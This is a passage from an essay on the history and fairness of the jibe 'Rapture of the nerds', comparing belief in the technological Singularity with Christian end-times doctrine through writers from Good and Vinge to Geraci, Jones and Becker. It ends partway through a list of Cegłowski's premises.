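# "Rapture of the nerds": the charge that belief in the Singularity is religion in secular form

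## What the phrase says and where it came from

"Rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make change too fast for anyone to foresee or control. The joke compares people who expect that event with Christians who expect Christ to lift them off the earth before the world's last troubles begin. Critics who repeat it are usually making the serious charge that programmers and science fiction readers who pride themselves on being rational have recreated the Christian end times with computers. They are saying that the Singularity is an eschatology, the term scholars of religion use for teaching about the last things, such as the end of history, judgement, heaven and hell, and that its believers mistake it for a forecast.

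The joke "rapture of the nerds" had reached print by 1998, when the Singularity was still a subject for novelists, a few computer scientists and some email lists. The writer Kevin Kelly was still using it in 2026. Both halves of the phrase are more precise than a joke needs to be, and whether the comparison seems fair depends largely on which version of each half a writer has in mind.

### Good's argument and Vinge's word

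The reasoning behind the Singularity goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

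Those steps don't determine how fast the machines improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The design times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, never add up to more than two years. If no physical limit intervened, infinitely many generations would fit inside those two years. That would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. Suppose instead that every generation takes a full year, because harder design problems offset the extra intelligence. The machines keep improving, perhaps very fast, but never reach such a point. An explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of adding more of it. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" happen and did not argue the point at length.

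Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the Singularity its name after running into a problem in writing stories. In a passage from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that (Roughly) Daily (2022) reprints, he describes trying to extend present technology in a straight line and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". Once greater intelligences than ours exist, he wrote, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The name compares the limits of a forecaster's knowledge to the centre of a black hole, where a physicist's equations stop giving answers.

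Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, turned the novelist's difficulty into a prediction with dates. Vinge adopted Good's feedback argument and listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer or a large network might wake up, people might link themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

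### The event that the joke borrows

The Rapture is a specific belief about the end of the world, based mainly on a passage in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In that passage Christ descends, dead believers rise, and living believers go up with them to meet him in the air. The English word comes from the verb in the Latin translation of the passage, which means to seize or carry off. Only true believers go, and in the most popular version they go suddenly, on a day that nobody can know, before the Tribulation, seven years of war and persecution that everyone else must live through. They leave early because God, in his mercy, spares them the wrath he is about to send on the earth. After the seven years Christ returns openly to rule.

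John Nelson Darby, an Anglo-Irish preacher, worked out this timetable in the 1830s, and American evangelicals spread it through annotated Bibles and later through paperbacks such as Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth*. Catholics, Orthodox Christians and many Protestants expect Christ to return but not to remove the faithful separately beforehand. Likening the Singularity to the Rapture therefore compares it to a fairly recent doctrine of one branch of Protestantism, although writers on both sides often extend the comparison to Christian hope in general.

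The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow gave the fullest early explanation of why the comparison seemed apt. His *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (2007) compares two stories about time. In one, which he found in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, the world has been getting worse since a fall from grace, and apocalypse comes when it runs out of ways to get worse. The other is the Enlightenment story of progress, in which each generation builds on the last. That story also needs an ending, since people eventually run out of improvements to imagine, and Doctorow thought that science fiction had supplied one in the Singularity, a mirror image of the religious apocalypse.

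Doctorow's argument relies on his description of Vinge's Singularity as the moment when a proposed technology, usually called mind uploading, lets people move their minds from brains into software, run them faster and copy them. David Harmon, a reader who commented under the column, thought this was much too specific. He remembered the term as originally meaning only that some technical advances would have effects so sweeping that nobody living beforehand could predict the society that followed.

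Harmon's objection, though made in a comment thread, is important because the strength of the comparison depends on what "Singularity" means. If it means uploading, almost every part of the Rapture has a counterpart: the chosen leave their bodies, escape death and go up into something like heaven, while others stay behind. If it means a limit on prediction, the two ideas share only a sharp break in history. Vinge's own definition is closer to Harmon's. But many of his enthusiastic readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and uploading was a large part of the attraction for them.

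### Who said it first

People had noticed the Singularity's likeness to religion before the phrase existed. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose earlier book on the Singularity called it the Spike, replied to Doctorow in the comments with a line from Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events coincided with real evidence of a coming singularity. The novel was published fourteen years before the turn of the millennium.

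Broderick also reprinted a passage from his own book, insisting that the Spike "won't be the Rapture" and that nobody expects to find Jesus there. He dated the passage to 1996, with small updates for an American edition of 2001. If the sentence about the Rapture was in the first edition, Broderick was already answering the comparison two years before its best-known appearance in print. The reprint doesn't show whether it was, because the passage also mentions that the world failed to end on 1 January 2000, which must have been added later.

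The most often cited use of the phrase is in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. In a September review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) quoted the book's description of the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", with "for" rather than "of". The novel is set in the twenty-fourth century, and its central figure, Ellen May Ngwethu, leads the force that guards human space against the post-humans around Jupiter. Gotthardt (2023), in *The Cassini Division*, describes these post-humans as godlike descendants of people who transformed themselves with technology centuries earlier. They have already destroyed Ganymede, one of Jupiter's moons. In 2012 a reader, Jef Poskanzer, recalled the line as Ngwethu mocking the Outwarders, the novel's name for the people who transformed themselves.

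The joke therefore first appeared in public as a soldier's insult aimed at her enemies. Ngwethu is not a neutral judge. Her society lives by a doctrine called the True Knowledge, which Shalizi summarised as self-interest plus might makes right, and he finished the book unsure whether she was humanity's saviour or the greatest mass murderer in history. MacLeod did not fully share her outlook. In *Response* (MacLeod, 2015), he traced the True Knowledge to his reading of egoist writers such as Dora Marsden, and said that he had used it to justify a moderate social democracy, which is far from Ngwethu's conclusions. He also mentioned his presbyterian upbringing, so he knew the joke's religious side from inside a church, though presbyterian teaching does not usually include a separate Rapture.

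Within a few years the wording had shifted to "of the nerds". Doctorow and his fellow novelist Charles Stross used that form on a small book that came with the magazine *Argosy* in the mid-2000s, and in his 2007 column Doctorow attributed it to MacLeod as if MacLeod had written it that way. The slight change improves the joke by making the nerds the ones who rise, whereas "for nerds" suggests a product aimed at them. The echo of the 1984 film comedy *Revenge of the Nerds* may also have helped. By then the line was common enough to annoy its targets, and Broderick complained that Doctorow was repeating MacLeod's "sarcastic jab" again.

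The case that MacLeod coined the phrase weakened in September 2012, when Doctorow and Stross answered questions about their new novel on The WELL, an online forum. In that conversation, published as *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a participant quoted a *New York Times* article that credited MacLeod with the phrase. Stross replied that MacLeod himself said he had "acquired" it elsewhere. Stross could not remember where, but promised to ask him again.

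This is second-hand testimony from a man who admitted that his memory was vague, but it fits MacLeod's own position. Reference works report that MacLeod denies having coined the phrase, citing his *Aeon* essay "Communism failed. What about the ideal of global humanity?" There is little reason to doubt him, since he is giving up credit for a famous joke. He probably heard or read the phrase somewhere, then put it into print and made it famous.

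It is unclear where he found the phrase, but one plausible place is the Extropians mailing list, where transhumanists argued in the 1990s about uploading, superhuman machines and computers the size of planets. Stross told Newcomb (2012), in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, that he had been on the list or an early successor since 1991, and that he first ran into MacLeod there. MacLeod's *Aeon* essay also seems to have drawn on the list's old quarrels. In November 2012 Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, posted a link to what appears to be the same essay under an earlier title, and remarked that he had always known a certain thread would eventually cause trouble for the list's members. Stross (2012), in *An old skeleton tumbles out of the list closet*, responded to Sandberg's question of whether people could share a common human identity without religious fictions, and suggested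 an updated Stoicism. Neither of them discussed who had invented the joke.

MacLeod and the people he was teasing read the same messages, but this doesn't establish that the phrase appeared on the list. The surviving archive might not settle the matter either. According to a comment on Luke's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk, the public copy begins in 1996, five years after Stross joined. A quip from the early 1990s, or one spoken at a science fiction convention, might have left no trace there.

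### The novel that took the phrase as its title

Doctorow and Stross did more than anyone else to settle the phrase's wording, almost by accident. Stross emailed Doctorow, whom he had not yet met, an abandoned opening of about a thousand words in which a man wakes in a bathtub after a wild posthuman party. Doctorow added to it and sent it back. As Stross explained to Newcomb, they continued in pieces of 300 to 2,500 words, each editing the other's last addition before writing his own, until they had a novella called "Jury Service". A sequel, "Appeals Court", followed, and *Argosy* issued the two together as *The Rapture of the Nerds*. When the publisher Tor asked for a whole book, they wrote a third part, which makes up the second half of the novel published in September 2012.

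The story is set on Earth near the end of the twenty-first century. About a billion people remain, and the rest have uploaded themselves into a cloud of computing machinery so thick that it obscures the sun. The minds in the cloud sometimes spam Earth with plans for disruptive inventions, and juries of randomly chosen humans decide which ones to allow. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who dislikes technology, is summoned to serve on a jury. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Huw's parents abandoned him when they ascended to the cloud, and his jury duty leads to a conspiracy, a flight to North America, a change of sex and encounters with fundamentalists.

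The title suggests an attack on people who long for such a future, and much of the book is farce at their expense. But in its world the Singularity has happened, and the heaven exists, though it is full of bored, ill-mannered minds. Rob Myers, another participant in the discussion, asked whether the book was a singularitarian *Left Behind*, after the bestselling Christian novels about people who miss the Rapture. A singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and wants to bring it about or shape it. Stross left the question for readers to decide, but it is a good one, because Huw is still on the ground after his family has gone up.

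Neither man was simply mocking the Singularity. Doctorow told the forum that the book reflected "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. In the exchange with Doctorow and colleagues, Stross agreed that it would be rather cool if everyone uploaded to an AI heaven tomorrow. "I'm a skeptic, not a hater," he wrote, adding that he would not call himself an optimist.

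Stross and Doctorow, the two best-known users of the joke, had also helped to spread belief in the Singularity through their earlier novels. *There and Back Again*, a scholarly article on transhumanism in science fiction and popular science, names Stross's *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* as novels that encourage this belief by making uploading and technological immortality seem normal. Stross called *Accelerando* a non-cynical treatment of the subject and said the new book was partly an argument with it.

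Stross was less relaxed about the religious comparison itself. He told Newcomb and the forum that the supposedly hard-headed ideas of singularitarians had "a profoundly theological undertone", and that anyone who lifted a corner of "the extropian rug" would find first-century Christian apocalyptic ideas underneath. When Myers asked whether those ideas really began with Christianity, Stross replied that they were older and had circulated among Jewish sects in Judaea. His position had hardened by 2018, when *Dude you broke the future* offered the rule of thumb that something which looks like a religion probably is one, and Stross gave up the Singularity altogether as a way of explaining the present. His view of machines changed much less, and in both years he wrote that artificial intelligence need not resemble human intelligence any more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

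Readers were bound to credit the phrase to Doctorow and Stross's novel *Rapture of the Nerds* because it is the book's title. The acknowledgements thank editors and agents but do not mention MacLeod, so they give readers no reason to look for an earlier source. Within days of the novel's publication, one participant in the WELL discussion was sure that he had recently seen the expression in somebody's book. He asked whether it was *Accelerando* or one of Stross's novels about the Eschaton, a godlike artificial intelligence whose name is Greek for "the last thing". Poskanzer pointed him to MacLeod's *The Cassini Division*.

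Other writers varied the phrase. Richard Dooling called his 2008 book about intelligent machines *Rapture for the Geeks*, keeping MacLeod's "for" but changing "nerds" to "geeks". The blog post *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) makes the religious charge without the joke, through the words "Robot Cult" in its title and a reference to the apocalyptic "subculture" of the singularitarians. In 2012, Kirkus Reviews' *The Rapture of the Nerds* explained the Singularity to general readers as "the technological Rapture", which drops the nerds and nearly all the mockery. *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future that is apparently by Stross, uses the phrase as a synonym for the Singularity without explaining it. Its answer to "The Singularity?" is "Forget it", and the next sentence begins "The rapture of the nerds".

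## The case that the Singularity repeats religious end-times belief

Critics who mean the phrase "Rapture of the nerds" seriously make three claims. They say that belief in the Singularity has the same parts as belief in the end times, that it descends from that older belief, and that this religious origin has damaged believers' judgement. The claims need different kinds of evidence, because two beliefs can be alike without any historical connection, and an idea that came from religion can still be true.

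### The same parts

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, needed a science for a dissertation on religion, science and art, and picked robotics because robots were cool, he recalled in *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness. He found that roboticists had written the most religious things he had ever read. The two most important authors were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that people would move their minds into machines. Kurzweil brought the prediction to a much larger audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

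Geraci named this kind of writing "Apocalyptic AI" and compared it with ancient Jewish and Christian books such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In those books, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and then set up a new kingdom. Because sin has tainted human beings, they will need glorified bodies to live in it. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) lists three features of this outlook: alienation within the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. Geraci later added a fourth, a dualistic view of the world. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) includes all four in its summary of his theory.

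All four are easy to find in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*. The dualism is between mind and body. Moravec considers putting a human brain into a robot, objects that this would keep our biggest handicap, the brain, and asks how to get the mind out of it. The alienation is a fear of being left behind. People who lived for ages with ordinary brains would spend the time "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines described their discoveries in baby talk.

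His remedy is an operation in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the program and the original tissue, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the old body dies. The patient wakes in a "shiny new body" of the style, colour and material they chose. Spare copies of the mind make permanent death very unlikely. The transcendent new world follows when such minds spread from the sun and turn lifeless matter into more mind, perhaps until the whole universe thinks. Moravec later called this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil writes of the universe waking up.

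Geraci and Robinson also see a similarity in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, machines make a paradise on earth before biological life gives way to something else.

The fit is impressive, but some of it depends on using the terms loosely. The dualism of the ancient books sets good against evil and a dying age against a new one, while Moravec's sets software against hardware, which is not a moral distinction. He has no judgement day and no damned, and his new world is not obviously a heaven for people. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) imagines programs and uploaded humans trading with each other for memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear. A human mind that still needed a simulated body would do badly there, like someone in a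 deep-diving suit among dolphins. To compete, it would replace its parts one by one, and Moravec admits that the result would no longer be human. The dead do return, since minds that powerful could recreate the human past in perfect detail, but those minds would do it for their own purposes and might change what happened.

Moravec also supported his forecast with calculations, which Revelation does not contain. He estimated that the retina sends out a million results ten times a second and that a computer needs at least a hundred instructions to produce each one, or at least a billion instructions per second. He took the whole brain as equal to 10,000 retinas, which gives ten trillion instructions per second. The computing power a dollar could buy had been rising a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal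 computer to do so in forty.

Geraci complains that such work lends scientific authority to apocalyptic hopes, and the example illustrates this. The arithmetic gives a date for the hardware, but it does not show that the surgeon's program would be conscious, that it would be the same person as the patient, or that the universe will wake up. These least-supported parts of the forecast are also the ones that look most like religion.

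In 2012 the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a narrower comparison, between Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole C. Carlson, dated the end of the world from a saying of Jesus that "this generation" would not pass away until all the signs had come true. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and he counted a generation as about forty years, which put the end around 1988. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is about 2045. Cole-Turner asked of both forecasts how different the future will be, what will cause the change, and in what stages it will come.

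Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the universe itself to be transformed, whereas many people expect ordinary history to continue, perhaps faster, and many others expect to go to a better place. Lindsey thought that Christ would loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth. Believers would already have new bodies, free from ageing and pain, and could apparently eat without gaining weight. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through "dumb" matter and reorganise it for computation. He also discusses a suggestion by the futurist John Smart that advanced civilisations create new universes and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of Lindsey's Rapture.

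The biggest difference is who causes the transformation. In Lindsey's account, God does everything important. People can decide whether to accept Jesus, but they cannot direct events, and technology mainly makes their wickedness more destructive, as nuclear weapons do. In Kurzweil's account, people build the technology that transforms the world, and something like God arrives at the end of the process instead of starting it. Cole-Turner warned against making too much of this contrast, because the human role also shrinks in Kurzweil's account once machines surpass people, and superhuman intelligence completes the transformation.

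That is true of what happens after the Singularity, but there is a large difference beforehand, because Kurzweil's readers can work on the machines and may find that they don't do what he predicted, while Lindsey's readers could only prepare themselves. Cole-Turner also found a difference in mood between Lindsey and Kurzweil, whose confidence that the future is benign reminded him of gentler evangelical writers such as Rob Bell, the author of *Love Wins*. He thought Vinge, who allowed that superhuman intelligence might be hostile, was closer to Lindsey.

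The two forecasts look most alike in their stages. Lindsey's begins with crises in the Middle East, followed by the Rapture, the Tribulation, Christ's return, a thousand years of peace, a last revolt and a remade cosmos. Kurzweil's begins with faster computers, followed by uploading and the Singularity, after which intelligence fills our region of space, then the whole universe, and possibly other universes. Cole-Turner concluded that both men expect the changes to start within a generation, to come in distinct steps, and to be knowable in advance. The last expectation is odd in a theory of the Singularity, because Vinge had used the word for a point beyond which prediction fails, and Kurzweil resembles Lindsey most when he describes what comes after that point.

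Looser comparisons are easy to make, but they prove less. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* came out in May 2011, the day before the preacher Harold Camping expected Judgement Day to come. It lists eight parallels, among them immortal bodies and an end to predation, since some transhumanists hope to raise animals to moral awareness. But one of the eight is that both events usher in a new age, and people have expected the same of revolutions and electricity. Cole-Turner's comparison is more convincing because he also looked for mismatches and reported them.

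### Where the ideas came from

The physicist Richard Jones gives the fullest account of transhumanism's religious ancestry in his essay *Transhumanism has never been modern*. He credits the "Rapture" joke to MacLeod and thinks the joke hurts because it contains a deep truth. He traces transhumanism through British and Russian routes back to medieval millennialism, the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of this world into a perfect one.

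Jones traces both routes back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages. In his scheme, Jesus ended the age of the law and began the age of the gospel. An age of the spirit would soon follow, in which the saints would reign for a thousand years. Augustine and other church fathers had read such prophecies as being about each believer's inner life, but Joachim's readers expected them to come true in history. Jones follows the historian Norman Cohn, who held that the three-age scheme passed through Hegel and Marx into every later theory of historical inevitability. Jones hears an echo of Joachim in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

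The British part of this line is the best documented. Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that the biologist Julian Huxley and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane began writing about transhumanism in the 1920s, after the First World War had shown what science could do to people. Huxley coined the word "transhumanism", according to Geraci, when he revised a 1927 book after the Second World War. The Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined humanity giving up the body, spreading through space as atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps finally "resolving itself entirely into light".

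The influences on Bernal's forecast are harder to establish. Jones points to his Catholic upbringing, which the title of Bernal's book hints at, and to a 1923 pamphlet in which Trotsky expected the human species to remake itself by artificial selection. This evidence makes religious and Marxist influence plausible but does not show that Bernal got his forecast from either source.

The Russian route begins with Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century philosopher who thought humanity's common task was to raise the dead. People would learn to control every atom, reassemble the bodies of their ancestors and settle them on other worlds. Jones says Fyodorov profoundly influenced Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the provincial schoolteacher whose work on rockets made him a hero of the Soviet space programme. The historian Asif Siddiqi broadly agrees, telling Atlas Obscura that Fyodorov's ideas were "in some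 ways deeply embedded" in Tsiolkovsky's scientific writings.

In *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, Hagemeister (2021) doubts that Tsiolkovsky was Fyodorov's disciple. Fyodorov wanted to bring back particular people, but Tsiolkovsky thought that death was an illusion, because the living atoms that make up a person scatter and later join happier combinations. On that view, nobody needs to raise the dead, and the individual doesn't survive. Hagemeister also argues that writers in the last decades of the Soviet Union invented the tradition of "Russian cosmism", the school that Jones says Fyodorov founded.

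Hagemeister traces Tsiolkovsky's ideas to a different religious source, Theosophy, an occult movement that taught the ascent of souls through higher and higher forms. Tsiolkovsky's home town, Kaluga, was the movement's most important Russian centre after St Petersburg. Hagemeister is certain that Tsiolkovsky knew the Theosophists' writings, some of which a local press published. Tsiolkovsky also believed that more advanced beings sent him signs in the sky. If Hagemeister is right, the critics' general point still holds, because esoteric religion helped to inspire real rocket science, but Tsiolkovsky no longer belongs to the line that runs back to Joachim.

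The evidence linking Tsiolkovsky to modern transhumanists is mixed. Jones cites Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers*, a history that connects Tsiolkovsky's thought with the American space-colony enthusiasts of the 1960s and 1970s and with Eric Drexler, whose proposals for molecular machines transhumanists took up. That is a plausible path of influence, but other connections were made in retrospect. e-flux's *No Man's Space* places the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, among the techno-optimists who were growing interested in cosmism around 2012, long after Moravec and Kurzweil had published their main ideas.

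Some of the most striking links are only resemblances. Tsiolkovsky, like Bernal, thought humanity would shed its body and become radiation, and Hagemeister notes that Moravec's hopes are similar. But the fullest account of Tsiolkovsky's "radiant humanity" comes from his friend Alexander Chizhevsky and was first published in 1977, so it can't have been Bernal's source. The link to Joachim is the weakest. Jones relies on Cohn for the whole passage from Joachim to Marx, and quotes no transhumanist who had Joachim in mind.

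Geraci thinks Moravec and Kurzweil absorbed apocalyptic ideas that were widespread in the United States, then used religious language on purpose, though neither belonged to a traditional faith. His account therefore doesn't depend on an unbroken line of influence. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) supports it by comparing the United States with Japan. If robotics naturally led people to dream of uploading, engineers in other cultures should have the same dream. In Japan, Geraci instead found a story in which robots join the sacred life of this world. Shinto priests performed rites when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differ in much besides religion, and Geraci himself says the subject needs considerably more data.

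The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn describes the same kind of influence on her own life in a passage on the Oxford Martin School's website. She grew up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture. Later she carried a book by Kurzweil everywhere in her backpack, afraid that someone would see it, and thought of it as something like a secret gospel. This is a single case, but it shows the two beliefs meeting the same need.

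### Wishful thinking and destiny

Jones does not think that religious ancestry makes an idea false. Plenty of good ideas came out of religious thinking, he says, and some came out of Marxism. But he worries that bad habits came with them, and that people who don't know the history of their ideas will have trouble telling the good ideas from the bad habits. He names two such habits.

One part of the charge is that the belief is wishful thinking. Kurzweil predicts a future with a benevolent superintelligence and no scarcity or death, arriving in time for the people now hoping for it. Jones accepts that the first people to dream of flying looked silly until someone flew. But he says "show me" to anyone who thinks a technology for raising the dead is in sight, and he wants evidence from existing technology, not an extrapolation from past progress.

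The other habit is technological determinism, the belief that technology will follow its course whatever people choose. Jones considers this the more harmful of the two because it could prevent the progress it assumes. People who think progress is certain have little reason to do the hard work it requires, or to deal with problems such as climate change that might reverse it.

Transhumanists replied under the essay. David Wood pointed out that the movement's standard FAQ covers existential risk at length and contains no guarantees, and that the movement's best writers discuss possibility far more than inevitability. Jones granted that this was partly fair, but said that he cared about the ideas that reach the wider culture, and that Kurzweil sells far more books than the careful writers do. This is a reasonable defence of his choice of target, but it limits his conclusion to a popular version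 of transhumanism rather than everyone in the movement.

Giulio Prisco, another transhumanist, conceded more. He agreed that transhumanism is essentially a religious movement, though he admitted that most of his colleagues don't think so. But he said people like him make plans rather than predictions, and asked what was wrong with wishful thinking if it keeps a swimmer going when the shore is almost out of sight. Jones liked the image and replied that the question is which direction to swim in.

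Kurzweil is open about the religious side of his forecast. Speaking to the Academy of Achievement, he called technological progress "fundamentally a spiritual process", because people have always described God as infinite in intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and evolution increases these qualities exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near* he adds that evolution never reaches the infinite. Reviewing the book in *Philosophy Now*, Williams quotes his remark that an awakened universe is "about as close to God as I can imagine". Kurzweil has also written of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits him and the other authors with being honest about their spiritual claims.

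Honesty is no defense against Jones's charge, though, and this argument about God is a good test of it. Kurzweil has decades of figures on the price of computing. In the Academy of Achievement interview, he used them to answer people who expect Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, to run out. He said that computing had already changed its underlying technology five times and that growth had continued each time. Even if he is right, nobody has similar figures for beauty or love. Kurzweil goes from a measured trend in computation to a claim that goodness will grow too, and that growth in goodness is what makes his future worth longing for.

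Bad judgement about the Singularity could have serious consequences, because the forecasts reached people with money and power. Geraci reports that Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and that a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped found with Google's support, opened at a NASA research park and drew more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. None of this shows that the officials or donors chose badly.

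The science journalist Adam Becker makes the case at book length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Introducing an interview with Becker, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Hendrix (2025) describes the book's targets as dangerous and unscientific ideas that drive Silicon Valley's leaders. Becker treats uploading, the Singularity, space colonies and human-level AI as parts of one vision, which another interview, *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, sums up as technological salvation. He argues that this vision leads powerful people to believe technology can cure every ill, and that accepting physical limits would help them see their real political choices more clearly.

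The political scientist Henry Farrell admires the book but draws an older comparison. His *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) likens the believers to the Renaissance alchemists who sought endless wealth and life, and who got money for it from the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II. Alchemy is a closer match than the Rapture in one respect, because alchemists, like Kurzweil but unlike Lindsey, expected to produce the great change by their own skill.

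Farrell also describes the harm that most directly worries Becker. Longtermists, who give the lives of people in the far future as much weight as lives today, can come to see climate change as a small setback compared with the quadrillions of lives that AI might make possible or prevent. Whether they are mistaken depends partly on how likely those futures are, and each part of the vision needs its own evidence. For example, a machine that outperformed every mathematician would support I. J. Good's prediction about intelligence but would not show that Moravec's patient would wake up after the operation.

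## The case that the resemblance proves little

Many defenders of the Singularity admit that it sounds religious, but deny that this is evidence about whether it will happen. The critic Dale Carrico argued in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) that what he called "Superlative" futurism, which gives technology a sublime importance, borrows the imagery of religion and meets the needs that religion usually meets. Nick Tarleton, a singularitarian, replied in the comments that dismissing whatever sounds religious is generally a good rule of thumb, but "reality is under no obligation to always conform to it". People may treat a technology religiously and still manage to build it. He thought that whether a small group could do so soon was largely a technical question, which Carrico kept refusing to discuss.

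Carrico answered that people can hold a technical discussion about something that doesn't exist. His example was monks debating how many angels fit on the head of a pin, a debate that had clever participants, factions and moments of real creativity. He was right that a sophisticated debate doesn't prove that its subject exists. But the same is true of debates that turned out to matter. Another commenter asked when it would first have been useful to discuss nuclear weapons in public. Any helpful answer is a year before anyone had built one, when most people would have taken the subject for science fiction.

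### Religious ancestry

Jones, who traced transhumanism to medieval prophecy, granted that religious ancestry doesn't make an idea false. A commenter under *Transhumanism has never been modern* went further, arguing that because religion once dominated intellectual life, almost every secular philosophy has religious predecessors, and so does science. If good and bad ideas both have religious ancestry, we can't use that ancestry to tell them apart. David Wood added that treating an idea's precursors as a limit on what it can become is itself a kind of inevitabilism, the fault Jones found in transhumanists.

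Alchemy is a good example of an idea outgrowing its origins. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the believers, imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton. Newton would look up the Philosopher's Stone, the substance that turns base metals into gold, and find that we have it, since nuclear reactions can make gold, though it is radioactive and nobody wants it. The alchemists were right that one element could become another, but wrong about how and what it would be good for. Believers in the Singularity could likewise be right that superhuman machines will arrive but wrong about immortality.

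The commenter under Jones's essay also thought that futurism corrects itself. Transhumanists had once been keen on Timothy Leary's hallucinogenic drugs and on space colonies, the commenter said, but had lost interest in both as rival ideas competed for attention. Jones replied that bad ideas can do a lot of damage before people discard them, and that those with deep cultural roots often last longest.

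A belief's origins count against it when they explain it so fully that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Someone who expects to live forever mainly because death is frightening would expect it just as firmly if it were impossible, unlike someone who expects faster computers because computers have been getting faster. Jones's demand, "show me", separates the two kinds of belief. It is fair to ask this of anyone who promises to resurrect the dead, since we lose little by waiting for a demonstration. It is a less satisfactory answer to a warning that machines will escape human control, because a demonstration would come too late to help.

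### Where the Singularity differs from the Rapture

Some defenders reject the comparison outright. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous campaigner Singularity Utopia (2011) called the Singularity the opposite of religion because it relies on human powers instead of God's. Critics who conclude that the two are the same because both promise a wonderful future are reasoning like someone who concludes that a car is a cheetah because both are fast.

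The analogy is a good reply to anyone who says that the Singularity literally is a religion, but not to the more careful charge that people are bad at judging promises of paradise, whoever makes them. The rest of the article rather supports that charge. It presents immortality, free travel to any planet and an end to superstition as things to look forward to, calls the Singularity "based wholly on science", and attributes disagreement to intellectual poverty.

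George Dvorsky gave different reasons in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the author Ramez Naam. He was annoyed by a *Popular Science* article that had called the Singularity a faith-based initiative. He said that speculative fiction has real predictive power and that our technologies may well escape our understanding and control. The claim about fiction is weak unless somebody counts the failed predictions along with the successes. The claim about control is a reason to investigate the Singularity rather than to expect it.

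Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that the Singularity has a proposed physical cause, the intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophy journal paper that Riley Harris summarises, and part of the defenders' point is that such an argument is possible. Anyone can ask whether each round of AI self-improvement would be harder than the last, but no similar question applies to how believers rise into the air in the Rapture, because they attribute it to a God who can do anything.

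Cegłowski breaks the mechanism down further than most of its supporters do. He lists six premises:

- Thinking minds exist.
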